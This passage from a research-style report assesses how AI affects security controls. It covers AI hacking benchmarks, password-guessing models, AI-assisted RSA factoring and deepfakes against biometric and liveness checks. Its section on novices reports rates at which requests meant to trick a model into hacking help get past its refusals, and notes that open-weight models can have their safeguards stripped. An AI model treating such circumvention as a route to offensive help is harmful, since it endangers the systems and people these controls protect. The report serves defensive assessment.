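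A second analysis, which compared the size of the effect task by task, was less clear. The estimated chance that a person with the code would do better than a person without it was 59%, where 50% would mean no difference. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, so the result was not statistically significant. Eight tasks are very few for this kind of analysis, and the code most likely helped somewhat.

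Among people who worked both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of their gap to the top performers. Part of this may be luck, since people who do badly once often do better the next time, whatever tools they have. But the pattern is consistent with AI supplying something that stronger participants already have, and it matches RAND's larger estimates for novices.

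### How long a task can AI complete?

In early 2023, the longest hacking tasks that AI could complete on its own half the time were ones that would take a human expert less than ten minutes, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By mid-2025, they were ones that would take an expert more than an hour.

The institute's newer estimates use a stricter measure, an 80% success rate. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of tasks models could complete at this success rate was doubling every eight months, or growing a little less than threefold a year. Its February 2026 estimate, based on models released since late 2024, was a doubling every 4.7 months, which implies nearly sixfold growth a year.

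Two models then beat the faster trend. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, though each would take an expert an estimated eight hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI lifted a limit on computing. Because the longest task takes 12 hours, AISI could no longer accurately measure the limits of these models' abilities. It also couldn't tell whether the results were a one-off jump or the start of an even faster trend.

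The exact doubling time is uncertain. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. The trend is also based on only a handful of models, although leaving out any one of them kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The two groups' estimates differ by about a month, but at either rate a two-year-old assumption about attackers would be badly out of date.

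AISI's method also understates what models can do. AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) to compare old models with new ones. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. The Decoder reports that no model solved it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Every model would have failed under the usual cap, but with a larger budget, a later version of Mythos Preview solved it in six of ten attempts.

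*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found no point at which more computing stopped helping. Each doubling of the computing budget produced roughly the same amount of further progress. An attacker can therefore make up for some lack of skill by paying for more computing.

### Are the test systems too easy?

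Practice systems differ from real ones in ways that favour the attacker. The designers have usually left a way in, and nobody is watching. An attacker in a capture-the-flag challenge knows that a solution exists, which a real intruder can't assume. If an agent's activity is conspicuous in a real company's network, someone may disconnect it, but in most tests such activity has no consequences.

Newer tests largely avoid planted flaws. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware without adding any weaknesses. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the highest category, "Elite".

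AISI went further by building an entire simulated company network, called Zero Energy, with no deliberate way in. The network follows many standard defensive practices, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Two of the three models that AISI tested broke into it every time they finished a run, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the median times and costs:

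| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The agents had no login credentials and no internet access. AISI says that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its earlier simulated networks. ENISA's smartcard rules treat that kind of work as expert work, so on this network, at least, AI supplied skill that the standards assume is scarce.

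Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a configuration mistake in AISI's test gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. They began roughly where an intruder would be after getting a first foothold, so the test is weaker evidence of whether they could get in from outside. AISI plans to test getting in and operating inside the network separately. The network was also smaller than most corporate ones and had no real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

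Most importantly, Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team, so the result can't show whether the models would have gone unnoticed or kept their access after being spotted.

A direct test of that objection came in April 2026. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, ran an AI attacker against simulated networks, first with nobody defending them and then with AI agents that fixed weaknesses, watched for intruders and responded to them. The outcomes for four of the networks, with the most effective defence for the first two, were:

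| Simulated network | No defender | AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| Small practice network, 6 machines | Attacker captured every flag | None |
| Larger practice network, 30 machines | Attacker captured every flag | None |
| Military intelligence exercise | Attacker took over all 16 machines | None |
| Company network exercise | Attacker took over 11 of 13 machines | 45% fewer machines, at a third of the speed |

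Active defence made a very large difference, so results from undefended systems can greatly exaggerate what an attacker would achieve against a well-defended one. But the experiment gave the defenders favourable conditions. In one of the three practice network setups, the defender had full control of every machine and could strengthen all of them during the attack. Few real security teams can change an entire company's systems in minutes without breaking something staff need.

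The quality of the defence mattered too, because detecting the attacker helped only when a competent response followed. On the company network, a smaller AI model detected the attacker ten times as fast as the leading model, but then locked itself out and failed to change the passwords and other credentials that needed changing. The attacker took over 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

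The attacker in that experiment also predates the Astra models, so the same defenders might not stop a newer agent. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect attack and defence to improve together, since both draw on the same models. That is plausible for organisations that use AI defensively. In one two-week exercise, AISI had models search a test copy of its research platform for configuration errors, and it found and fixed several real problems. A small business that never installs updates won't benefit from better defences, even as its attackers' tools improve.

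The objection is therefore strong for organisations with good monitoring but weak for systems that nobody looks after. RAND makes a similar distinction. It says it is reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now", and calls for future tests to include active defenders.

### Can novices get the strongest models?

AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards off, an option ordinary customers don't have. OpenAI told journalists it had tightened the safeguards before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. It reserves a more permissive version for approved security professionals. A novice who asks the public version to break into a company should get a refusal.

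Those refusals have become harder to get around. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes refusals a larger obstacle for beginners than they were in RAND's trial, where they slowed people down. But about one request in 12 still got through, and an attacker can keep trying until the company closes the account.

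The safeguards also work only on models that a company runs on its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June 2026. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

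In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, and the Kimi result suggests that the gap has roughly held. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, so if the gap continues to hold, anyone will be able to download an equally capable model between about March and June 2027. A novice would still need hardware that can run it, or someone willing to rent them that hardware.

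## Does AI make passwords and cryptographic keys easier to break?

AI models trained on leaked passwords guess passwords in fewer tries than most older tools. The improvement over the best of those tools is modest and appears only when an attacker can make about a million guesses or more, so a limit on login attempts works about as well as it did before. AI has made more difference to breaking cryptographic keys. In September 2026, AI agents helped two researchers factor the largest RSA challenge number yet, breaking a record set in 2020. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet.

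### Why the order of guesses matters

An attacker guesses a password by trying candidates from a list in order. A long enough list will contain almost any password, so a good guesser is one that reaches the right password early. Starting with "123456" will open some accounts at once, because it is popular in almost every leak, while going in alphabetical order could take years to open any. A password's rank is the number of guesses needed to reach it, and a better guesser gives people's passwords lower ranks.

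Suppose AI improves ranks tenfold. The figure is invented, but it shows where a gain of that size would matter:

| Attack | Rank without AI | Rank with AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, limit of 100 attempts | 300 | 30 | The attacker now gets in |
| Online, limit of 100 attempts | 1 million | 100,000 | The limit still holds |
| Offline, 10,000 guesses a second | 1 billion | 100 million | About 28 hours falls to 2.8 |

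NIST's current rules, SP 800-63B-4, allow at most 100 guesses, and a site can set a lower limit. With a limit of 100, a tenfold improvement in guessing matters only for passwords that used to rank between 101st and 1,000th. Those are very common passwords, which NIST separately tells sites to reject when users choose them. But the rules bind only US government services, and other sites may allow more guesses or accept weaker passwords. The limit also applies to each account separately, so attackers who don't care whose account they open may still find the few people with the most predictable passwords.

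Offline, a billion guesses at 10,000 a second take about 28 hours. The site could cancel a tenfold gain for the attacker by making each hash ten times slower to compute, but every genuine login would then take ten times as much computing too. NIST also requires a salt, a random value that the site mixes into each password before hashing it. Two people with the same password then have different hashes, so the attacker has to repeat the guessing for every account.

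AI can improve password guessing only because people choose their passwords in predictable ways. If a password manager picks 15 random characters, every combination is equally likely, so no order of guesses is better than any other. The same is true of six-digit login codes.

### Models that learn from leaked passwords

Older tools such as Hashcat and John the Ripper start with a list of words or known passwords and apply handwritten rules to produce variations, such as the same word with a digit at the end. Other methods learn from leaked passwords. Markov models, which researchers first applied to passwords in 2005, predict each character from the few before it. Probabilistic grammars, from 2009, learn templates such as a word followed by two digits. In 2016, researchers introduced FLA, a neural network that also predicts the next character but can use more of the password to do so. PassGPT,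 from 2023, predicts the next character with the same type of neural network that chatbots use.

The line between AI and "traditional" methods is blurry because Markov models and grammars are also machine learning. These systems all train on passwords, whereas a general chatbot trains mostly on ordinary text.

Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues (2025), in *MAYA*, compared six neural models under the same conditions, which earlier studies had rarely done. They used eight leaks from 2009 to 2016, including passwords from a gaming service, a dating site, a Chinese shop and Russian email accounts. For each leak, they trained the models on 80% of the passwords and tested them on the rest. Each model could make up to 500 million guesses, and the researchers left out passwords longer than 12 characters. The average shares of test passwords guessed were:

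| Model | All passwords | 4–7 characters | 8–10 characters | 11–12 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLA | 49.2% | 73.0% | 36.4% | 11.6% |
| PassGPT | 37.2% | 55.6% | 26.9% | 12.6% |
| PLR-GAN | 14.9% | 33.0% | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| PassFlow | 12.8% | 28.2% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| VGPT2 | 11.8% | 29.7% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| PassGAN | 8.9% | 19.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

FLA, the oldest of the six, performed best. Much of what neural networks add to password guessing was therefore available years before ChatGPT, and defenders have had a long time to account for it.

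The older tools also did better than the table might suggest. On the two smallest leaks, Hashcat beat every neural model except FLA. On LinkedIn and 000webhost, the two hardest leaks, a probabilistic grammar came within a few percentage points of FLA. Hashcat fell behind on the larger leaks, partly because the researchers limited it to the same number of guesses as the models, which covered only a small part of its large dictionary. An experienced user might have got better results from it.

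Learning helps because unusual passwords are often small variations on popular ones. FLA guessed 83% of the most common 5% of passwords and 47% of the least common 90%, nearly all of which appeared only once in their leak.

A real attacker would usually do worse than these averages, because the models were trained and tested on passwords from the same site. FLA guessed 45.5% of the test passwords from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, after training on Taobao passwords, but only 18.7% after training on RockYou, a leak from an American gaming service. The drop was smaller between some sites whose users speak the same language. FLA guessed 36.4% of LinkedIn passwords after training on LinkedIn and 31.5% after training on RockYou.

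The allowance of 500 million guesses is also generous. A machine making 10,000 guesses a second would need about 14 hours to get through them, and if the site uses salts, it would need that long for each account. A million accounts would then take nearly 1,600 years. AI shortens that time only by finding some of the passwords earlier.

### How much better are the newest models?

Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari (2026), in *PassGPT+*, tested whether general knowledge of language helps. PassGPT learns from passwords alone. For PassGPT+, they took GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that had already learned from ordinary web text, and trained it further on 9.5 million RockYou passwords. This took 30 hours on one consumer graphics card. They then tested it on 2.4 million other RockYou passwords of up to ten characters. The shares guessed were:

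| Guesses | Hashcat | PassGAN | PassGPT | PassGPT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0095% | 0.010% | 0.010% | 0.0093% |
| 100,000 | 0.092% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.085% |
| 1 million | 0.69% | 0.38% | 0.50% | 0.78% |
| 10 million | 4.65% | 2.04% | 4.25% | 5.66% |
| 100 million | – | 6.73% | 19.37% | 22.53% |

Hashcat cracked slightly more passwords than PassGPT+ at up to 100,000 guesses, and PassGPT+ cracked more from a million. At 10,000 guesses, the difference was about five passwords out of 2.4 million. Since 10,000 is already a hundred times as many guesses as NIST allows online, the study provides no evidence that AI makes a limited number of attempts more dangerous. But it doesn't test the limit directly. The researchers removed every password that also appeared in the training data, which would have included the popular ones an online attacker tries first. An attacker can find those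 without AI by counting the passwords in a leak.

The gain offline is much smaller than the tenfold improvement in the earlier example. If we interpolate between the rows of the table, PassGPT+ would need about 8 million guesses to find as many passwords as Hashcat finds with 10 million. At 10,000 guesses a second, that cuts the time from about 17 minutes to about 13. The advantage may be larger with 100 million guesses, but there is no Hashcat figure for comparison.

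Anand and colleagues credit PassGPT+'s improvement over PassGPT to GPT-2's knowledge of language. That is plausible, since people build passwords from words and names, but PassGPT+ also has more layers and trained for three times as many rounds. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these effects and that they ran each test only once. They also didn't compare PassGPT+ with FLA. FLA beat PassGPT by 12 percentage points in Corrias and colleagues' benchmark, while PassGPT+ beat PassGPT by three in Anand and colleagues' test, so PassGPT+ may not be the best model, though it is the newest.

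Success rates from different studies are hard to compare. On RockYou, PassGPT guessed 48.9% of passwords in the benchmark but 19.4% in the table above. The benchmark allowed five times as many guesses. It also kept common passwords in the test and removed them from the training data, while Anand and colleagues did the opposite. Both studies count each distinct password once, however many people use it. RockYou contains 32.6 million passwords but only 14.3 million distinct ones, so neither study's rate is the share of accounts an attacker would open. That share would probably be higher, because popular passwords are easier to guess.

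PassGPT+ remained effective over time. After training on RockYou, which leaked in 2009, it guessed 17.7% of a sample from a 2020 collection of leaks, from which the researchers had removed every RockYou password. That is 79% of its success rate on RockYou. People's password habits evidently change slowly, so an attacker doesn't need recent data to exploit them.

Matching the leading models may not require a neural network. *KAPG* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined a Markov model with an outside list of popular words, such as terms from the COVID-19 pandemic. In tests on twelve password leaks, it did about as well as FLA. The abstract reports average improvements over "state-of-the-art models" of 36.5% within a site and 74.7% across sites, but those gains are over three older statistical methods. Knowing which words are currently popular seems to help at least as much as using a more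 elaborate model.

All these comparisons also give each method the same number of guesses, which can make AI look more effective than it is. If a site has used a fast hash, against NIST's advice, an attacker with good hardware can test billions of guesses a second. Yang and colleagues' system generates only about 588,000 a second, so a cruder tool that tries far more guesses might crack more passwords. Trying likelier passwords first helps most when the hash is slow, because the attacker can test fewer guesses.

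NIST now requires passwords to have at least 15 characters when they are the only check. Neither Corrias and colleagues' benchmark nor the PassGPT+ test included passwords that long. In the benchmark, success fell steeply with length, to about one in eight at 11 or 12 characters. NIST's minimum is eight characters when there is a second factor. These models do well against passwords of that length, but the attacker also has to get past the second factor.

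### The publicity about PassGAN

PassGAN, which came last in the benchmark, is probably the most famous of these systems. In 2023, the website Home Security Heroes reported that it could crack about half of a set of common passwords in under a minute, and many news outlets repeated the figure. The technology site Ars Technica replied that conventional tools did as well or better.

The later evidence supports that reply. With 10 million guesses, PassGAN found 2.0% of the passwords in the PassGPT+ comparison and Hashcat found 4.65%. Hashcat would have needed only about 4 million guesses to match PassGAN's result. One reason is duplication: Corrias and colleagues found that only 55% of the passwords PassGAN generated were unique. The "under a minute" claim also reflects the passwords and the hardware more than AI, because almost any method quickly cracks common passwords that a site hasn't protected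 with a slow hash.

### Can a chatbot guess one person's password?

Everything so far concerns guessing as many passwords as possible from a large group. An attacker targeting one person can also use personal details such as a birthday or a pet's name. These details could matter more for online logins, where the attacker has to guess correctly within the first hundred tries.

Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *When Intelligence Fails*, tested how well three general language models could guess passwords without being trained on them. They generated 20,000 artificial user profiles, each with details such as a name, birth date and hobbies, and gave each model ten guesses per profile. TinyLlama guessed correctly for 1.34% of the profiles, Falcon-RW-1B for 0.64% and Flan-T5-Small for 0.57%. Five classic methods guessed correctly for between 17% and 31%.

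Even these low scores overstate how well the models guessed passwords, because the researchers ignored capital letters and symbols when comparing guesses with passwords. When they required an exact match, as a login would, none of the three models guessed any password correctly.

This is weak evidence about the chatbots people use today. The three models are tiny by current standards, with about a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) or fewer. The study also used fictional people generated by software, so the classic methods may have done well because their rules happened to suit artificial passwords. The paper is also inconsistent. Its conclusion names Flan-T5-Small as the best language model, but its table puts TinyLlama first, and it reports the rule-based method's success rate as 33% in one place and 22% in another.

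The gap between the models and the classic methods is too large for small errors to account for. A plausible explanation is that a model trained on ordinary text knows which words go together but may not know how people turn a name and a year into a password. PassGPT+ suggests that training on leaked passwords supplies that knowledge. Nobody seems to have run the same test with a leading 2026 model and real people's passwords, partly because it would raise ethical problems. So we don't know whether current AI greatly improves guesses at a particular person's password, which is the kind of guessing where an improvement would most weaken a limit on attempts.

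A chatbot might also help a beginner install and run an existing cracking tool. The attack would then require less expertise but no fewer guesses, and none of these studies measures this effect. An attacker who has stolen a password, or found one that its owner reuses elsewhere, doesn't have to guess.

### RSA keys and the records of September 2026

People don't choose cryptographic keys, so the keys don't reflect human habits that a model could learn. An attacker has to find a weakness in the mathematics or do an enormous amount of computing. RSA, one of the oldest and most widely used systems, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Its public key contains a very large number, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key and impersonate its owner, for instance by signing a login challenge.

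Researchers track progress in factoring with challenge numbers from an old contest. The largest factored by 2020 had 829 bits, and that record stood for more than six years. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the help of Devin, the company's coding agent. Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude on 19 September. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

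The agents mainly saved engineering labour. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that they adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, and that the computation then ran on idle machines. Rewriting complicated mathematical software for different hardware normally takes specialists a long time. The method was not new, and the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) describes the year's records as "faster engineering, not a math break".

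The computing still had to happen. The best published method for numbers of this size is the general number field sieve, and the work it needs to factor a number N grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)<sup>1/3</sup> × (ln ln N)<sup>2/3</sup>)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula leaves out practical costs such as memory, so it is better for comparing sizes than for predicting a bill. Taking the 896-bit number as the unit, it gives:

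| Size of number | Status | Work compared with 896 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | Factored in 2020 | 0.15 |
| 862 bits | Factored 3 September 2026 | 0.4 |
| 896 bits | Factored 19 September 2026 | 1 |
| 1024 bits | Older keys | About 30 |
| 2048 bits | Common minimum today | About 35 billion |

The 896-bit number therefore took nearly seven times as much work as the 2020 record, and no agent removed that work. In ENISA's terms, AI reduced the expertise needed, but most of the equipment was still needed.

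It is hard to tell how much labour AI saved, because nobody had similar researchers attempt the same job without it. Two records in 16 days after six years without one is striking, especially as each came from a single researcher and an agent. But graphics processors had also become much better since 2020, and the long gap may partly reflect a lack of interest, since factoring another challenge number brings little reward except prestige.

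The records matter most for 1024-bit keys. Breaking one would take thirty times the work of a job that ran on idle machines, which is expensive but within reach of a large company or a government. Ivezic reports that Weis thinks many organisations with data centres full of graphics processors could break these keys. Using the processors for this also takes skill, but agents have now reduced how much is needed.

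Such keys were already below NIST's minimum of 112 bits of strength, which corresponds roughly to a 2048-bit RSA key. The blog post *New RSA number factored* rates an 862-bit key at 74 bits, and a 1024-bit key comes to about 80. A site that follows NIST's rules therefore has no 1024-bit keys, and the risk is to old equipment that nobody has updated. An attacker would also have to repeat nearly all the computing for each key, so a key is worth attacking only if it opens something valuable or many devices share it.

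AI has since begun to reduce the computing needed as well. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found a way to factor these keys with less computing and another way to reduce the computing needed to forge signatures with them. These methods differ from Lu's and Weis's records because they reduce the computing for everyone who uses them, however good their engineers are, so the factor of 30 in the table may now be too high.

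Better engineering is far from enough to break 2048-bit keys. Even if agents made the software a thousand times as fast, breaking one would still take 35 million times as much computing as the September record. Only a new mathematical idea or a large quantum computer could make up the difference.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics

New mathematical attacks on cryptography may now be emerging. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics rather than in one product's code, so updating a single product would not fix them. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, and they are withholding their methods.

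They didn't name the systems affected. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who said his company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, the other main family of public-key cryptography. Passkeys commonly use elliptic curves. Three days before the joint statement, the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. This relies on different mathematics and is designed to resist quantum computers.

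The figure of 35 billion for a 2048-bit key therefore applies only to publicly known methods. If the hidden weaknesses do affect RSA, the real number could be lower, and outsiders can't work out by how much. The companies and officials who know the details say there is no immediate threat, which suggests nobody in that group can yet break such keys cheaply. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, adds that researchers expect the attacks to improve.

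AI has also been used to study the replacements. In November, Anthropic shared results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of NIST's post-quantum standards, the main one being a new attack that would need a large quantum computer. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who review such claims, concludes that the attack needs vastly more computing than the best earlier ones against the current standards. Even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The attack matters because it shows that the security of these systems could grow more slowly than cryptographers had believed if designers scaled them up in a certain way. CIRG expects the attack to be improved, but still recommends moving to the new standards because a quantum computer could break the older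 systems with far less effort.

Anthropic also reported finding no better attack on the mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers. When a strong AI system tries to break a design and fails, that is some evidence that the design is sound. The evidence is more useful if the company also says how hard it tried, and CIRG asks AI companies to publish this.

Access controls are less vulnerable here than stored secrets. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and new keys can't protect data that someone has already copied. To get past a login, an attacker has to forge a signature while the site still accepts the old key, so breaking that key is useless once the site has replaced it. Some controls, such as six-digit codes from a phone app, don't depend on public-key cryptography, so factoring doesn't help against them.

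Replacing keys in time is easier for some owners than for others. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they intended. A website can often switch with a software update. A smartcard or door reader with cryptography built into its chip may need new hardware. Its owner may also have to worry about side channels, such as power use, which can reveal a key without any factoring.

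## Can AI-generated voices, faces and behaviour pass identity checks?

AI-generated voices and faces can pass many identity checks. In one 2026 experiment, a speaker-recognition system accepted between 43% and 83% of cloned voices, depending on the cloning program. The best commercial tests for fake faces let through only a few per cent of them, but most other commercial tests let through many more. A face is easier to copy than a cryptographic key because strangers can see it. How useful the copy is to an attacker depends on what else the login requires.

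### How a biometric check decides

A biometric system stores each user's face or voice as a template, a list of numbers that describes it, and scores later attempts against that list. These invented figures show what happens when a designer moves the acceptance threshold on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Threshold | Owners rejected, out of 1,000 | Strangers accepted, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 100 |
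| 70 | 20 | 10 |
| 80 | 80 | 1 |

Only the threshold of 80 meets NIST's limit of one false match in 10,000. But at that threshold the system rejects 8% of owners, and Temoshok and colleagues recommend rejecting less than 5%, so the designer would need a more accurate system to meet both.

A fake of one owner's face that scored 85 would pass at all three settings. NIST's limit doesn't cover such fakes, and Temoshok and colleagues give that gap as one reason for restricting biometrics.

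Even without fakes, face matching is more likely to confuse two people if they are demographically similar. In 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested 16 commercial systems that match a selfie to the photo on an identity document. Ten met all its minimum thresholds and five met its stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the median system falsely matched demographically similar people about 11 times as often as random pairs.

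### What a test for a live person adds

A good photograph of someone's face can score as highly in face matching as the face itself. Many systems therefore add a liveness test, meant to establish that a living person is in front of the camera at that moment. Passive tests only analyse the image, while active tests require the user to do something, such as turn their head. If the face matches and the liveness test passes, the system accepts the person present as the rightful owner of the identity (*Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images*, 2025).

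That reasoning fails with a live face swap, because the matching face and the live movements belong to different people. A real person moves and follows instructions while software replaces their face with the victim's.

An attacker can show the sensor a fake, such as a mask or a printed photo (a presentation attack), or feed false data into the system behind the sensor (an injection attack). A product that does well against presentation attacks can still do badly against injection attacks, so a buyer needs to know which the laboratory tested. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2017), the first edition of the main international test standard, covers only attacks at the sensor. A European specification, iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*, gives guidance on testing for injected data.

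### Cloned voices

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three open-source programs, giving each program 20 minutes of each speaker's real speech. Their speaker-recognition system, set to accept the wrong person once in 10,000 attempts, accepted clones from the three programs 43.1%, 56.2% and 82.7% of the time.

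The researchers themselves trained the system they tested, using a published design and public recordings, although the abstract says that cloned voices bypass "commercial" systems. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about the system on a bank's phone line. The tested system may also have been weaker on the test voices because its training recordings came from a different collection.

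A bank could add a detector for synthetic speech. The best one in the study had an equal error rate of 0.83%, meaning that when set to make both kinds of error equally often, it misses 0.83% of fakes and flags 0.83% of real speech. But it had trained on fakes from the same three programs. On 326 recordings that included speech from eight systems absent from its training data, the rate was 24.84%. A bank using it at that setting would challenge about a quarter of its genuine callers and miss about a quarter of the fakes.

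Background noise also raised the error rate, to 16.24%, but training on noisy recordings brought it down to 2.55%, so noise looks solvable. New cloning programs are harder to prepare for because the detector's makers can't train on them in advance. Temoshok and colleagues avoid the problem by banning voice comparison from US government logins.

### Faces on a phone or laptop

Tests of remote face checks give very different results, partly because they cover different parts of the check. Kim, Paik and colleagues (*Breaking High Confidence*, 2026) tried fabricated faces on a commercial face-matching service, without any liveness test. DHS tried physical fakes on 18 commercial liveness tests, as reported in Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (*Not All Challenges Are Equal*, 2026) built a prototype that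 asks users to perform random actions and attacked it with live face swaps. Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (*X-rated Compliance Theater*, 2026) tested the selfie checks that adult websites in four European countries use to estimate age.

| Test | System | Sample | Fakes accepted | Deployed product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Face matcher alone | Standard set of face photos | Over 92% | Yes |
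| DHS, best passive system | Liveness test | 645 volunteers, three phones | 1.7% | Commercial, in a test facility |
| DHS, only active system to meet every threshold | Liveness test | As above | 3.3% | Commercial, in a test facility |
| Firc and colleagues | Liveness test with deepfake detection | 108 sessions, six people | 2.8% | No |
| Lavermicocca and colleagues | Selfie age checks | Ten providers | Deepfakes passed at eight of ten | Yes |

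The matcher in the first row used a strict threshold that its maker recommends for police work. As in the invented example, the strict threshold gave little protection against a face built to match. But the researchers could see the service's similarity scores, which a login page would not need to show. The 92% figure also doesn't estimate how often fakes pass a complete identity check, which would include a liveness test.

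The DHS rows show the best products, and most of the others did much worse. Eight of the 12 passive systems rejected few enough genuine users, but only one of the 12 stopped enough fakes. Paravision (2026), which makes that system, says the next-best passive system missed eight times as many fakes, about 14%. One active system stopped every fake but rejected about 6% of genuine users, slightly more than the 5% DHS allowed. The fakes ranged from printouts and screens to masks and more expensive equipment. People showed all of them to the camera, so the tests didn't measure how these products would handle an injected face swap.

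Firc and colleagues tested injected face swaps. Their prototype accepted two of 72 attacks and rejected four of 36 genuine sessions. The test had only six volunteers, so the true rates could be quite different. The researchers also excluded sessions that timed out and did not record how many there were, so the share of genuine users who failed to get through may have been higher.

Asking users to perform random actions made fakes easier to detect. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.878 at separating fakes from real faces while users sat still and 0.988 while they performed the actions. But one type of action made the fakes from one program harder to detect, so the choice of actions needs testing again whenever face-swap software changes.

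The age checks were weak even without deepfakes. Lavermicocca and colleagues counted a fake as successful if it passed within three attempts. Ordinary recorded videos passed at eight of the ten providers, the same number as deepfakes, and social-media face filters passed at nine. AI should matter more for identity checks, which require a particular person's face, than for age checks, where any adult face will do. Two providers detected the injected video when they compared the selfie with an identity document. However, four of the eight providers that accepted uploaded documents let through obviously fake ones, so a better face check alone would not have made those four secure.

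Making liveness tests stricter can also shut out genuine users. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial passive systems with 634 volunteers. The vendors had aimed to reject 1% of genuine users, but the systems rejected an average of 4% in office lighting and 14% in low light. One system rejected almost nobody in office lighting, but it rejected 66% of people using one of the phones in low light. A company that loses customers this way has a reason to loosen the test, which would probably let in more fakes.

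Entrust, which sells identity checks, reported that deepfake detections had risen 165% in a year, according to CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver’s Licenses Are Targeted* (2026). Attacks may have increased, but the figure would also rise if Entrust gained customers or improved its detector. It excludes undetected fakes, so it can't show how often deepfakes succeed.

### Puzzles meant to keep software out

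Many websites ask visitors to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to be easy for people and hard for software. It is meant to stop programs from creating accounts or trying logins in bulk, but it doesn't check who the visitor is. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), people solved 93.3% of the puzzles, and every AI model tested did far worse.

A year later, the best AI agent came close to that figure, though on different puzzles. Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, tested eight agents on ten types of simulated CAPTCHA. The success rates of the top three were:

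| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
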